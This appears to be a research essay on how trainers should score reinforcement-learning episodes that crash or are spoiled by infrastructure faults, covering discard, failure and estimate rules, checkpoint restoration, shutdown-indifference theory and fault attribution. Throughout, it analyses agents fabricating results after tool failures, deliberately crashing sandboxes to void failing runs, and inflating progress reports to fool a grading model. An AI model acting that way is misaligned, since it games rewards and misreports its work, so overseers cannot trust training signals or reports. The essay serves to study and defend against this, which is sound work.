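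Most of this was probably not concealment. Fabrication was most common, at 38%, when a tool returned incomplete data that looked normal, and agents rarely repeated the faulty call. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) likewise found that agents reported a failure honestly when they could see it in the tool's response. One extra sentence in the prompt, naming a way to report failure, reduced dishonest answers by an order of magnitude. But oversight can't explain everything, because in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, agents still fabricated in 15% of runs where the operating system had refused them access to a file.

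Neither study varied the rewards in training, so they can't show whether penalties cause fabrication. The closest training evidence comes from Wei and colleagues, who worked with factual questions and separately analyzed those that almost no method could answer. When training scored "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, the model answered nearly all of these questions falsely. When training scored it higher than a wrong answer, the model admitted ignorance on 84.5% of them and answered the other 15.5% falsely. This supports the idea that penalties cause fabrication, but the test involved missing knowledge, and models may behave differently when a tool breaks.

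In *AgentOmnia*, the Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team (2026) examined agent training runs with suspiciously high rewards. In one, the agent had made up prices for groceries missing from a list and then falsely claimed to have verified the total. The grader rewarded the made-up prices, but a single run can't establish whether a penalty for missing data encouraged the agent to invent them.

But partial credit for something that merely looks right can also encourage agents to make things up. In *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model that got partial credit for tool calls with wrong values filled in arbitrary values when it was unsure. The developers switched to giving those calls zero. As of late 2026, there is little evidence that penalties for visible faults teach agents to hide them. A direct test would be to train copies of one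 agent with different scores for a reported fault and count how often each copy hides faults.

Trainers can reward honesty without waiting for that test by keeping crashes at the bottom of the scale and scoring an explicit report of a fault above a wrong answer. Doing this with fixed scores can be risky, as Gao and colleagues' collapsed model shows. They instead reward abstaining only if no attempt in the group succeeded, and otherwise score it as a wrong answer. They phase this in after a first stage focused on accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% wrongly, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% when all three outcomes had fixed scores.

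### Protecting honest runs

When infrastructure is more reliable, scoring spoiled episodes as failures does less harm, and there is less reason to discard them. Fixing faults can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Pu and colleagues' early runs on everyday computer tasks levelled off at about 47% because their environment was silently corrupting episodes. After they stabilized it, comparable training reached 73% to 74%, although they can't separate the effect of fewer false failures from that of fewer lost episodes. *Avalon-M1* counts 49 environment repositories that needed fixes for faults that killed sessions, such as server stalls and memory limits.

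The trainer can also retry a crashed episode before scoring it. With one retry, the fragile method fails to finish only when both attempts crash, which happens 9% of the time, so it earns 0.91 × 0.8 = 0.73. But a fresh start also rewards an agent for crashing on purpose, as reruns do under the discard rule. The trainer can avoid this by restoring the episode to the point just before the crash. An agent that had a 10% chance of success then still has that chance. If the run crashes again, the trainer scores it as a failure. This works only if the trainer can restore the environment reliably. The Huawei team checked its own environments for a similar property, requiring that replaying a successful run always lead to the same state.

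Trainers can also apply the failure rule only to faults that the agent could have caused. Pu and colleagues did this on everyday computer tasks, scoring crashes the agent caused as 0 and dropping only those the server reported as its own errors. The Huawei team discards runs spoiled by outside faults, along with cut-off runs that pass basic checks, such as one for repeated tool calls. Other cut-off runs get a negative reward. The team did not mask every cut-off run because it thought that might favour longer responses. An agent could still learn to pass a repetition check by varying its calls until time runs out.

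Judging each run this way makes the rule more complicated. A trainer can keep the rule fairly simple by exempting only whole classes of fault that no agent could have caused and scoring every other crash as a failure. Some runs will still count as failures even though the agent didn't cause the crash, but the agent has no reason to cause one.

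## The case for estimating what the episode would have earned

The estimate rule gives a spoiled run the score it could have expected just before the fault. An agent with a 10% chance of repairing a bug averages 0.1 if it keeps working and gets 0.1 if it crashes the sandbox, so it gains nothing by crashing. If a server fails while an agent has an 80% chance, the agent gets 0.8, so the failure doesn't lower its expected score. With exact estimates, the trainer can remove the incentive to crash and avoid penalizing agents for outside failures without working out who caused the fault.

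The failure rule deters voiding but penalizes bad luck, while the discard rule doesn't penalize bad luck but fails to deter voiding. In the earlier comparison of careful and hasty repairs, the estimate rule restores the true figures of 80% and 60%. A random server failure may stop a careful run that is going well or badly, but the estimates for careful runs average 0.8.

Discarding episodes can mislead a trainer even when no agent is voiding them. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post on how to stop an agent without affecting what it learns, shows this with a small worked example. In a simpler example, a repair method succeeds one time in three and otherwise leads to a state in which the software always crashes. If the trainer deletes the crashed runs, the method appears never to fail. If the trainer instead credits each crashed run with the value of the state before the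 crash, which is zero because the repair has already failed, the method gets its correct score of one in three.

The estimate has to include future costs as well as rewards. The agent that needed 20 more steps at a penalty of 0.02 each, with a 10% chance of success, could expect −0.3 from continuing. A crash at that point should therefore earn −0.3 rather than 0.

### A learned value at the time limit

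Many reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate the reward still to come with a learned value function. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, used it to handle time limits that exist only to make training more efficient. After each step, they train the value function toward a target y:

y = r, if the task itself has ended

y = r + γ v̂(s′), otherwise, including at a time limit

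Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the state it led to, and v̂(s′) is the predicted value of that state. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The method rests on an identity for a run that starts from state s at step t and is cut off at step T:

v(s) = E[rewards from t to T + γ^(T−t) × v(S_T)]

The last term is the value of the state at the cutoff. If that value is right, the expected return is the same wherever the cutoff falls.

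Suppose a walking robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If it never falls, its value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the trainer treats the cutoff as a real ending, the target for the last step is 1, although the same posture earlier in the run was worth 100. The value function then learns an average of the two, which is too low. Adding the discounted value of the steps that would have followed corrects the target to 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.

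Pardo and colleagues tested this on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. An agent trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, an agent had to push a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, but in tests of 1,000 steps the corrected agent reached far more targets than the standard one. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements from this correction, especially on the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah, whose runs reach the time limit more often.

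Pardo and colleagues say the method works for any early ending that isn't part of the task, but needs reliable predictions. The predictions must be more reliable when the agent can cause a crash than when a time limit ends the run. A fixed limit cuts runs off whether the prediction is too high or too low, so the errors can largely cancel out, but an agent that crashes its own runs can do so when the prediction is too high.

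### Finishing the interrupted run

A trainer doesn't need to predict the result of a run that can be resumed. In *Belayer*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a system that resumes interrupted runs of language-model agents in sandboxes. After an action finishes, Belayer freezes the sandbox and saves its files and running processes, along with the text the model has seen and written so far. If the sandbox crashes, Belayer restores them from the latest complete checkpoint and the model continues from there.

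Belayer does most of the saving while the model is writing its next response, when the sandbox would be idle anyway. It saves a checkpoint if the expected benefit is at least as large as the expected delay. For example, if the next step has a 1% chance of crashing and 300 seconds of work is unsaved, a checkpoint prevents an average loss of 3 seconds, so it is worth making if it delays the run by 3 seconds or less.

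In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model repairing software, Zhou and colleagues made sandboxes crash with a probability of 1% per step. Restarting the crashed runs from scratch made this stage of training take 48.7% longer than it did with no crashes and no checkpoints. Restoring them with Belayer, which saves checkpoints selectively, added 1.5%.

| When the system saves | Solid-state drive | Hard disk |
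|---|---|---|
| After every action | 12.5% | 276.7% |
| After every third action | 6.3% | 44.4% |
| When the expected benefit covers the delay | 2.1% | 21.6% |

To check that restored runs were correct, the researchers interrupted 593 runs of scripted actions at arbitrary moments. All of them ended with the same files and program state as uninterrupted runs. Belayer had a checkpoint ready in 530 cases and started from the beginning in the other 63.

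The estimate rule removes the incentive to crash only if the trainer restores the state immediately before the fault. Suppose an agent had a 50% chance of success at the last checkpoint and then made a bad edit that cut it to 10%. Belayer has the model write new actions after the checkpoint, because repeating old commands can duplicate their effects. Crashing would then undo the bad edit and return the agent to its 50% chance. If no checkpoint is ready, the agent gets a fresh start, as it would under the discard rule with a rerun.

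Restoring the earlier state is also better than letting the agent continue after it sees the fault. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, an injected out-of-memory error reached the model as ordinary output. The model treated it as a memory problem in the task and changed its next action, so it never found the real bug. A run like this can finish and be scored without anyone noticing that a fault spoiled it.

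Belayer can't restore anything outside the sandbox, such as a remote database that the agent has changed. It also handles only faults that the software detects.

### Averaging many continuations

A single continuation gives the right reward on average, but each result is either 1 or 0, even when the agent's chance of success is 30%. A trainer who wants a less noisy estimate can continue from the same point many times and average the results.

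Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* to find where coding agents go wrong. They define the value of a partly finished run as the probability that the same agent succeeds if it resumes from that point with its remaining step budget. To measure it, they rebuild the sandbox by re-executing the recorded commands, checking after each one that the output and files match the original. They then let the agent continue with fresh random choices and test the results.

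The main experiment used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Tracing how the value changed over 47 failed runs took 15,576 continuations, or about 331 per run. A trainer needs the value at only one point in each spoiled run, which takes far fewer continuations. But 32 continuations still leave a standard error of about 0.08 when the chance of success is 0.3. When the chance is 0.5, reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 100 continuations, and reducing it to 0.02 takes 625.

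The researchers successfully rebuilt the sandbox for 70 of the 94 runs they tried. The other 24 had printed values that change from one execution to the next, so the researchers couldn't confirm that the rebuilt state was the same. A trainer using this method would need another rule for about a quarter of spoiled runs.

The trainer also has to decide whether the step limit is part of the task before estimating what a cut-off run would have earned. Shen and colleagues define an unfinished run as having no value once it reaches the limit, because it has no steps left. Pardo and colleagues' method gives the same run the value it would have if it could continue.

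### Grading the partial work

Scoring whatever the agent left behind, such as a coding agent's half-edited files, is the easiest option, but it measures only the work done so far and not what the episode would have earned. Inspect has a setting that scores unfinished work in this way. Unfinished code can fail every test when it is one line short of a good repair, or pass nine tests out of ten when the approach is never going to work.

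Whether a partial grade for crashed runs encourages the agent to crash depends on how the trainer scores finished runs. Suppose the agent's work passes eight tests out of ten, and it has a 10% chance of passing them all if it continues. If finished runs earn the fraction of tests passed, the agent can get 0.8 by submitting its work and gains nothing by crashing for the same score. If finished runs earn 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, continuing earns 0.1 on average, so a crash graded at 0.8 earns eight times as much.

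The trainer could instead ask another language model to read the record of the run and judge how it was going. Shen and colleagues give some reason to doubt that this would work well. They had four OpenAI models mark the first mistake in each failed run, and measured the agent's chance of success just before and just after 95 of the marked steps. The chance did not fall at 64 of those steps. Two of the models also marked mistakes in eight out of ten successful runs.

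The damage often happened early, while the agent was still exploring. In one run, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and turned to the wrong part of the program. Before that step, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded, and afterwards none of 32 did. A search command looks harmless in the record, so a judge may notice the problem only when the agent writes the wrong repair. The judges might do better if asked to estimate the chance of success, which is a different task from locating a mistake.

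### Theory of agents that can be stopped

Research on shutting down AI systems has dealt with much the same problem. An agent that loses future reward when its operators stop it has a reason to resist, and one that gains by being stopped has a reason to provoke them. Stuart Armstrong proposed paying the agent compensation so that it would be indifferent. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, worked out the payment for an agent whose reward function changes from R to R′ partway through:

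C = V*(R) − V(R′)

V*(R) is the most the agent could have expected to earn under the old rewards after the change, and V(R′) is what it can expect under the new ones. An agent compensated in this way provably pursues the old rewards optimally until the change and the new ones optimally afterwards. A crash that ends all rewards makes V(R′) zero, so the compensation is V*(R), the value of the interrupted run.

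This formula assumes an agent that always acts optimally. Real agents don't, so it credits them with too much reward. If a perfect programmer would succeed from the current state 60% of the time and the agent only 10% of the time, a reward of 0.6 for crashing would give the agent a strong reason to crash. Armstrong and O'Rourke also give a more general formula that uses the agent's expected reward under its own policy, which is the figure a trainer needs.

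Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that exact indifference is brittle. In one example, an agent gets the same reward whether or not its operators shut it down, so it will avoid the shutdown button for even a trivial gain. Similarly, a coding agent that gets exactly the fair reward for a crashed run would crash on purpose for a trivial gain. This is easier to fix for crashes than for shutdown, because trainers usually don't mind if an agent avoids crashes, whereas designers of a shutdown button want the agent neither to avoid it nor to seek it. Trainers can therefore set the reward for a crashed run slightly below the fair value.

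*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines which learning algorithms are affected by interruptions. Its example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so the outdoor job earns only 0.5 on average. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor job more important. The fragile repair method lost to the safe one in the same way when crashes scored 0.

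Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, handle interruptions differently. Both update the value of an action using the value of what comes next. Q-learning uses the best available next action, even if an interruption forced the agent to do something else. Orseau and Armstrong prove that it still learns the best uninterrupted behaviour, provided the agent keeps exploring and interruptions are not too frequent early on. Sarsa uses the next action the agent took, so interruptions affect what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed.

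They leave open whether the same can be done for methods that adjust a policy directly, which include GRPO and most other methods for training language-model agents. Their proofs also concern interruptions imposed on the agent. If the agent crashes the sandbox by writing an infinite loop, that is its own action, and the trainer still has to decide what reward to give it.

### When the agent should learn from being stopped

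An agent that always receives fair compensation for crashes has no reason to prepare for them. *Human Control* (2023) explains that an agent compensated for shutdown acts as if nobody will ever stop it. Ignoring crashes is desirable if they come only from overloaded training servers. But if the agent's own memory use would also crash a customer's computer, the agent should learn to use less memory, and the estimate rule removes its incentive to do so.

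Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), studied agents that should learn from being stopped. In their model, the Termination Markov Decision Process, an observer watches the agent and adds up hidden costs for behaviour it dislikes. At each step, the observer ends the episode with probability

1 / (1 + e^(b − C))

where C is the total cost so far and b sets how tolerant the observer is. If b is 3, the observer stops an agent with no accumulated cost 4.7% of the time and one with a cost of 3 half the time. The agent earns nothing after it is stopped. It never sees the costs, but it can learn them by comparing the steps at which the observer stopped it with those at which it could continue.

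Their method then weights each future reward by the agent's estimated chance of still being active to collect it. The estimate rule in effect sets that chance to 1. The fragile repair method scores 0.56 with the weighting and 0.8 under the estimate rule.

The researchers tested this in a driving game in which a simulated passenger disliked collecting coins and could end the drive. Their agent scored 8.7 on average, compared with 5.9 for an ordinary agent that received a fixed penalty when stopped and 5.3 for one that received no penalty. When they modelled the passenger on the judgements of five people, the scores were 8.3, 7.4 and 4.9. The gap between 8.3 and 7.4 is too small to be convincing with only five training runs per method. In both tests, however, agents that learned from being stopped did better than those that ignored it.

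Memory use fits this model fairly well, since each program the agent leaves running makes a crash more likely. A network failure in the trainer's data centre, which the agent's behaviour can't affect, doesn't fit it at all. Exact estimates would remove the need for attribution if the only aim is to prevent voiding, but attribution is still necessary if the agent also has to learn which crashes it could have avoided.

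### How an agent can exploit the estimate

An estimate taken at the wrong time can bring back the incentive to void. If the trainer credits a crashed run with the task's average success rate, an agent gains as much by crashing as it would under the discard rule.

Shen and colleagues' results indicate how large that gain could be. In 30 of the failed runs, they found an early point, at step 7 on average, where a fresh start looked clearly better than continuing. When they restarted the agent, it succeeded in 39% of 240 attempts, against an estimated 26% if it had continued. An agent that crashed at those points and received the value of a fresh start would have gained about 0.13 per run.

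GRPO makes this mistake easy to make because it has no value function to track a run's progress. The only estimate it produces is the group's mean reward. Crediting a crashed run with that mean has the same effect on that run as masking it, though it makes the other runs' advantages slightly larger by reducing the standard deviation. Trainers who use GRPO have to get a better estimate from somewhere else. Li and colleagues' method of crediting single turns could supply one because it already resumes runs from the middle, but this would require many extra continuations.

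Errors in a well-timed estimate can also be worth exploiting. Suppose the errors average zero and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the agent knows each error exactly. With one opportunity to crash, the agent does so only if the estimate is too high. Its average gain is

0.1 / √(2π) ≈ 0.04

If an agent can choose the best of ten independent opportunities, its average gain rises to about 0.15. If it meets them one at a time and can't return to an earlier one, it still gains about 0.13 with the best strategy. Real agents would know less about the errors, so they would gain less. But they learn from many thousands of episodes, and they need only discover that crashing scores better in some recognizable kind of situation.

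The agent might also learn to create such situations. If the estimate comes from a model that reads the transcript, a confident progress report could make a hopeless repair look nearly finished, and the agent could then crash before anyone runs the tests. As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested this. The closest evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, whose agents learned to disguise their early exits.

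Training may never correct a learned value function that overestimates a state. Suppose the function gives a state a value of 0.5 when the true value is 0.1. If the agent sometimes continues from that state, the poor results lower the estimate, but if it always crashes there, the trainer credits it with 0.5 every time and never gets a result that would correct the error.

### Making the estimate harder to exploit

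The best protection is to finish the run from the point just before the fault. A single continuation is a very noisy measure of the run's value, but the agent can't exploit the noise because, when it decides to crash, it doesn't know how the continuation will turn out. Averaging a hundred continuations would reduce the noise but make the estimate no harder to exploit. A learned value function can have much smaller errors than a single continuation and still be easier to exploit if those errors follow a pattern.

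The agent may crash again during the continuation. If the trainer scores the second crash as a failure, voiding lowers the agent's expected score. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of success if it keeps working without crashing, but half of its continuations crash again. The continuations then earn 0.2 on average instead of 0.4.

When an episode can't be continued, the trainer can deduct a margin from the estimate. In the example with errors of 0.1, deducting 0.2 reduces the gain from one opportunity from 0.04 to less than 0.001, and the gain from the best of ten from 0.15 to about 0.008. Runs that crash by accident lose 0.2 too, but that does much less harm than scoring them as failures. In the comparison of repair methods, about 39% of careful runs and 10% of hasty runs crash. With the deduction, the careful method averages 0.72 and the hasty one 0.58, so the agent still learns the better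 method.

The right margin depends on the largest errors the agent can recognize, not on the average error. A deduction of 0.2 does little good if the value function overrates one kind of hopeless state by 0.5. The trainer can find such errors by finishing a random sample of crashed runs and comparing the results with the estimates. Those results also give the value function evidence it would otherwise lack about states where the agent always crashes.

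The trainer should also base the estimate on things the agent can't manipulate. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the danger with a robot that is supposed to give wristbands to adults at a concert and later serve drinks. It earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, so it gives everyone a wristband. They instead base the drinks reward on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID, which the robot's choices can't change.

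That solution doesn't carry over completely to spoiled runs. An estimate that nothing in the run could affect would have to be made at the start, and would give the agent the average score. The estimate has to reflect the agent's real progress but not its claims about it. A trainer can come close by ignoring the agent's reports, finishing the run from the saved files, and grading the result with tests that the agent can't see or alter. An older, fixed copy of the agent could finish the run, so that the current agent's tendency to crash doesn't affect the result. The older copy will usually be less skilled, which makes the estimate too low and leaves the current agent better off finishing the job itself.

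## Telling the agent's faults from the machine's

Most of the disagreement over spoiled episodes would disappear if the trainer always knew whether the agent or the machine had caused a fault. The trainer could discard the runs that the machine spoiled and score the other spoiled runs as failures. Agents would no longer lose reward because a server broke, or gain any by crashing their own sandboxes.

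Even if the trainer could always tell the agent's faults from the machine's, two smaller disputes would remain. Garbled runs come from the model itself, so attribution alone would give the trainer no reason to discard them, even where training on them makes the model collapse. The trainer would also have to decide whether an agent should learn to work around unreliable machines when its users will have them too.

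The trainer often has only a dead process and an error message to go on, and an agent that runs code can produce both.

### The quarantine rule in CANOPY

Pu and colleagues sort faults by cause in CANOPY, the training method they used on everyday computer tasks. They drop ("quarantine") a run only if the server software reports itself as the cause of the fault.

| What happened | What the trainer does |
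|---|---|
| The agent's code loops forever, or its requests make the run time out | Scores the run 0 |
| The agent's own program uses up the episode's memory | Scores the run 0 |
| The agent's requests corrupt the state of its own episode only | Scores the run 0 |
| A worker process dies because another episode used up the memory | Drops the run |
| A worker process crashes or stops responding | Drops the run |
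| Corrupted state spreads between episodes | Drops the run |
| A request fails because of the infrastructure | Drops the run |

The trainer drops these runs before it computes advantages, to keep false zeros out of the group's mean and standard deviation. Dropping them this early also gives an agent the most to gain from voiding a run if the agent's fault is wrongly attributed to the server.

The agent's faults are harder to separate from the machine's than the table suggests. All the episodes on a machine run the same policy, so when one episode uses so much memory that another crashes, the policy has still caused the crash. Dropping the crashed episode is reasonable, but the policy learns to use less memory only if the trainer also penalizes the episode that used it up. Corruption raises the same problem, because an agent that damages only its own episode gets 0, while runs are dropped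 if the damage spreads, and the rule doesn't specify what happens to the episode that started it.

Pu and colleagues call their attribution of faults a heuristic, and they know of no way to make it exact when an agent runs arbitrary code inside the environment's own processes. If the software attributes a crash to the server when the agent caused it, it discards the run and the group looks better than it was. Attributing a server crash to the agent adds a false failure, which they consider the more conservative error.

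They can't put an upper limit on how much dropping runs affected their results, because they didn't count the dropped runs or retrain the model with those runs scored as failures. Their logs show that the model never aborted a response during the 90 training steps, but this doesn't cover crashes in the environment.

The rise from about 47% to 73–74% after the environment was stabilized can't be credited to the quarantine rule alone, because the same reliability work included memory caps, automatic replacement of unhealthy workers, request timeouts and isolation between episodes. The training recipes before and after were also comparable but not identical. Better isolation may well explain more of the gain than the quarantine rule, since the corruption behind the earlier plateau was silent and a rule that drops only the faults a server reports would have missed it.

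### How often the machines are at fault

Machine faults can be common enough to mislead a team about why training is going badly. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes coding-agent training that often crashed or improved slowly. The team first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. They then audited a sample of early runs and found that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox.

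There were two main problems. The disks holding the sandboxes were about 95% full at peak times, which slowed the machines so much that timeouts spoiled 6–7% of runs. Separately, incorrect system settings made the tests return wrong results on 6–7% of samples. The team brought each of these two error rates below 1% and the overall error rate below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often.

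The wrong test results are harder to handle than the timeouts. A run with a reversed test result finishes normally and gets an ordinary score, so none of the three rules for spoiled episodes applies to it.

The fault rate also depends on the harness. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained the same model through three harnesses on one sandbox system. They excluded 7.1% of runs with Claude Code, mainly because of timeouts, and 6.4% with OpenCode, mainly because the environment failed to set up. With OpenHands they excluded 2.4%. A high exclusion rate is therefore weak evidence that the agent is at fault. The agent may still have caused some of the exclusions, because Du and colleagues exclude every run that exceeds its wall-clock limit, and an agent can exceed that limit by starting a slow program.

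Other teams divide such cases differently. *KISS* (2026), which tests agents on earth-science simulations, classes a run as limited by infrastructure if the agent was still working when its 60 minutes ran out. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) replaces failed training runs whose accumulated context exceeds a million tokens, because they take up too much of the host computer's memory. The shortage is in the machine, but the agent's own activity fills the context. Only failed runs qualify for replacement, so an agent that expects to fail could avoid a penalty by continuing past a million tokens. (The trainer does close one easy route by ending any episode after four code errors.)

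In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate infrastructure faults that the agent caused from external ones. They had a language model label sessions in which people used a coding agent. A provider outage counts as external. A fault counts as agent-caused if the agent leaves a server running on port 8000 and a later program can't use that port, or if a write fails because the agent has filled the disk with logs.

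In the real sessions for which Wang and colleagues also had an outcome, the model marked 304 external faults and 148 agent-caused ones. By that count, the agent caused about a third of the infrastructure faults, compared with only 14 of 153 on a set of training tasks. These are a model's judgements, and it was told to leave a box blank in doubtful cases, so both kinds of fault may be more common than the counts suggest.

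A trainer who looked only at the failed step would find a busy port or a full disk. The evidence that the agent caused the fault is earlier in the session, sometimes many steps back.

### Faults with two causes

Suppose a sandbox has 8 GB of memory. A faulty cleanup has left behind a program that uses 3 GB, and the agent then loads a 6 GB file. Either would have been harmless alone, but together they crash the sandbox. A trainer who has to choose between "agent" and "machine" will leave out one of the causes. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) instead lets reviewers record a primary cause and contributing ones.

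*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) measures how much the agent and the machine each contribute to a failure by changing one thing at a time and replaying the episode. It simulates a payment business in which messages between systems can arrive late, twice or never. In a typical case, a customer's payment goes through but the confirmation message is lost. The agent checks, finds nothing and closes the order, and the business loses money.

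Sharma splits the loss L into three parts:

L(π, w) = [L(π, w) − L(π, w₀)] + [L(π, w₀) − L(π\*, w₀)] + L(π\*, w₀)

π is the agent's policy, and w is the episode as it happened. In w₀, every message arrives properly. π\* is the best available policy without inside information. The first part is the effect of the infrastructure, the second is how much worse the agent did than π\*, and the third is what even π\* would have lost.

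In one episode the business lost $28. When Sharma repaired all the messages, the same policy lost nothing, so the infrastructure caused the whole loss. Two messages were equally responsible, because repairing either one would have prevented the loss.

Many existing methods for diagnosing agents vary only the agent's actions. Under such a method, the agent's mistake in this episode was not shipping the goods at the start, when it had no evidence of payment. Sharma planted faults in 365 episodes, and a simplified method of this kind blamed the agent in all of them, for a total of $114,383. This was inevitable because the method could not name a message as a cause, but the total shows how costly that omission can be.

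Testing one suspected fault at a time can also fail. In 70 of the episodes, Sharma planted two faults that were each enough to cause the loss. Repairing only one of them didn't prevent the loss, so a one-at-a-time test missed both. Repairing small groups of messages together found the cause in every episode with planted faults and took an average of 2.3 replays.

Sometimes the infrastructure effect is negative, meaning that faults help the agent. One policy shipped goods at the first sign of payment, and on balance it did better when messages went missing. Similarly, a crash can help an agent whose run is failing if crashed runs are discarded.

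Sharma tested fixed programs, not language models, so each replay gave one exact answer. A language model may act differently each time, so a trainer would need to average many replays. But if the trainer can repair the fault and let the agent continue, the result also provides the score the estimate rule needs.

### Comparing void rates

A team that can't tell whether the agent or the machine caused a particular fault can still look for patterns across many runs. It can count spoiled runs on easy and hard tasks, at successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and among runs that a monitor expects to fail. If an agent is voiding its failing runs, spoiled runs should become more common as its chance of success falls.

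Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs on easy tasks end in a void, and 60 of 1,000 on hard ones. ("Void" here just means a run that the trainer would discard, whoever caused the fault.) The combined rate is 70 in 2,000, or 3.5%. If difficulty made no difference, the gap between the two rates would have a standard error of

√(0.035 × 0.965 × (1/1000 + 1/1000)) ≈ 0.0082

The observed gap is 0.05, or 6.1 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about once in a billion comparisons. Fisher's exact test, which Wang and colleagues use on tables of this kind, gives a probability of about 4 in 10 billion.

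Both calculations assume that the runs are independent, but repeated attempts at one task may not be. With five attempts per task, the worst case is that all five always crash together. The comparison is then between 2 tasks in 200 and 12 in 200, a gap of 2.7 standard errors, which is still unlikely to be chance.

Hard tasks produce more voids, but the agent may not be the cause. Hard tasks take longer, so they are exposed to more machine faults. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of a server fault that ends the run. If easy tasks take 10 steps and hard ones take 62, faults will spoil about 1% of the easy runs and 6% of the hard ones. These are the rates in the example, even though the agent voided no runs.

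Dividing by the number of steps would remove this difference, since both kinds of task would have about one fault per 1,000 steps. It wouldn't correct for differences in memory use. If hard tasks involve larger files, their runs will hit the memory limit more often per step.

Comparisons across checkpoints have the same weakness. In Du and colleagues' training run with OpenHands, the average episode grew from 46.6 turns to 83.1. At a constant fault rate of 0.1% per turn, that growth would raise the share of spoiled runs from 4.6% to 8.0%, even if the agent's incentives and habits stayed the same.

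Predicted failure is a better guide if the team compares attempts at the same task that have used similar amounts of time and memory. Suppose a monitor splits the 1,000 hard runs into matched halves, one promising and one unpromising. Machine faults should spoil about 30 runs in each. If 5 of the spoiled runs are promising and 55 are unpromising, the agent is a much more likely cause, though runs that are going badly may also contain more honest mistakes.

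### Replaying the same actions

The team can test whether memory and time explain the extra voids by replaying the recorded actions from the 60 spoiled hard runs on a healthy machine with, say, four times as much of both. If 50 of the runs now get past the point where they crashed, the machine or its limits were probably responsible. If 55 crash again in the same way, hard tasks' greater need for memory and time is a poor explanation, because the actions end the run even with plenty of both.

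This check is the most likely to decide the example, but it can't settle every case. An agent might have learned to exceed an 8 GB limit by loading 10 GB it didn't need, and that run would survive the replay. An agent might also crash its sandbox by accident every time it attempts a certain kind of repair. For crashes that recur, the team therefore still has to compare the runs' prospects, as in the matched groups above.

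*CoArena* (2026) uses a similar replay when it turns failed runs into new test environments. The failure has to occur again when the software replays the original actions, and a separate reference run has to pass. The reference run is needed because any actions would fail in a broken environment.

Replay depends on restoring the environment accurately. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026), a training method that resumes runs from saved states, has to assume that a restored sandbox behaves like the original, and it lists network responses and random seeds as sources of variation. Shen and colleagues could not confirm an exact match for about a quarter of the runs they rebuilt. A crash that doesn't recur on replay is therefore weaker evidence about the cause than one that does.

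A team can also measure machine faults without an agent, by running solutions it knows are correct. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, an account of Amazon's sandbox service, did this with the 500 reference repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Fifteen (3%) got different verdicts under different conditions, 11 of them when the sandbox had no outside network access. Before training, they now check that each task's reference repair passes and that an empty one fails. They rejected two tasks because an empty repair passed.

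Generous resource limits make the remaining faults easier to interpret. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents, set its limits on time, memory and processing power by first running the tasks with far more than they needed. It has fewer timeouts and errors than the previous version, and most of the remaining errors are refusals by the model or answers that ran too long.

Setting two memory limits also helps. According to ZenML, which summarizes case studies of language models in use, Anthropic's research on this subject led to a recommendation that tests specify both a guaranteed allocation and a higher threshold at which the system kills the program. Suppose these are 8 GB and 12 GB. If a program dies while using 6 GB, the machine didn't provide the guaranteed memory. If it dies at 12 GB, the agent used too much. If it dies between 8 and 12 GB, both the machine and the agent contributed. Having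 two limits leaves the trainer with far fewer cases where the fault is unclear.

### Changing the agent or the score

Replaying recorded actions doesn't show whether training taught the agent to choose them. To test that, the team can run an earlier checkpoint on the same tasks and machines, with the same limits. If the model caused just as many faults per step before training, the training probably didn't teach it to void episodes. If faults have become more common for the same task, step count and memory use, the agent's behaviour has changed.

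One rerun of each task is rarely enough. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they counted. Voids are rarer than successes, so measuring their rate also takes a large sample. A team needs about 750 independent runs from each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the void rate from 3% to 6%.

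The most direct test changes what the agent gains from a void. The team trains two copies of the model from the same checkpoint, on the same machines and tasks. For the first copy, the trainer drops every spoiled run. For the second, it scores a random half of the spoiled runs as failures. A lasting difference in void rates would mean that the agent can influence the faults. If the rates stay equal, the faults may be outside its control, or the training may have been too short.

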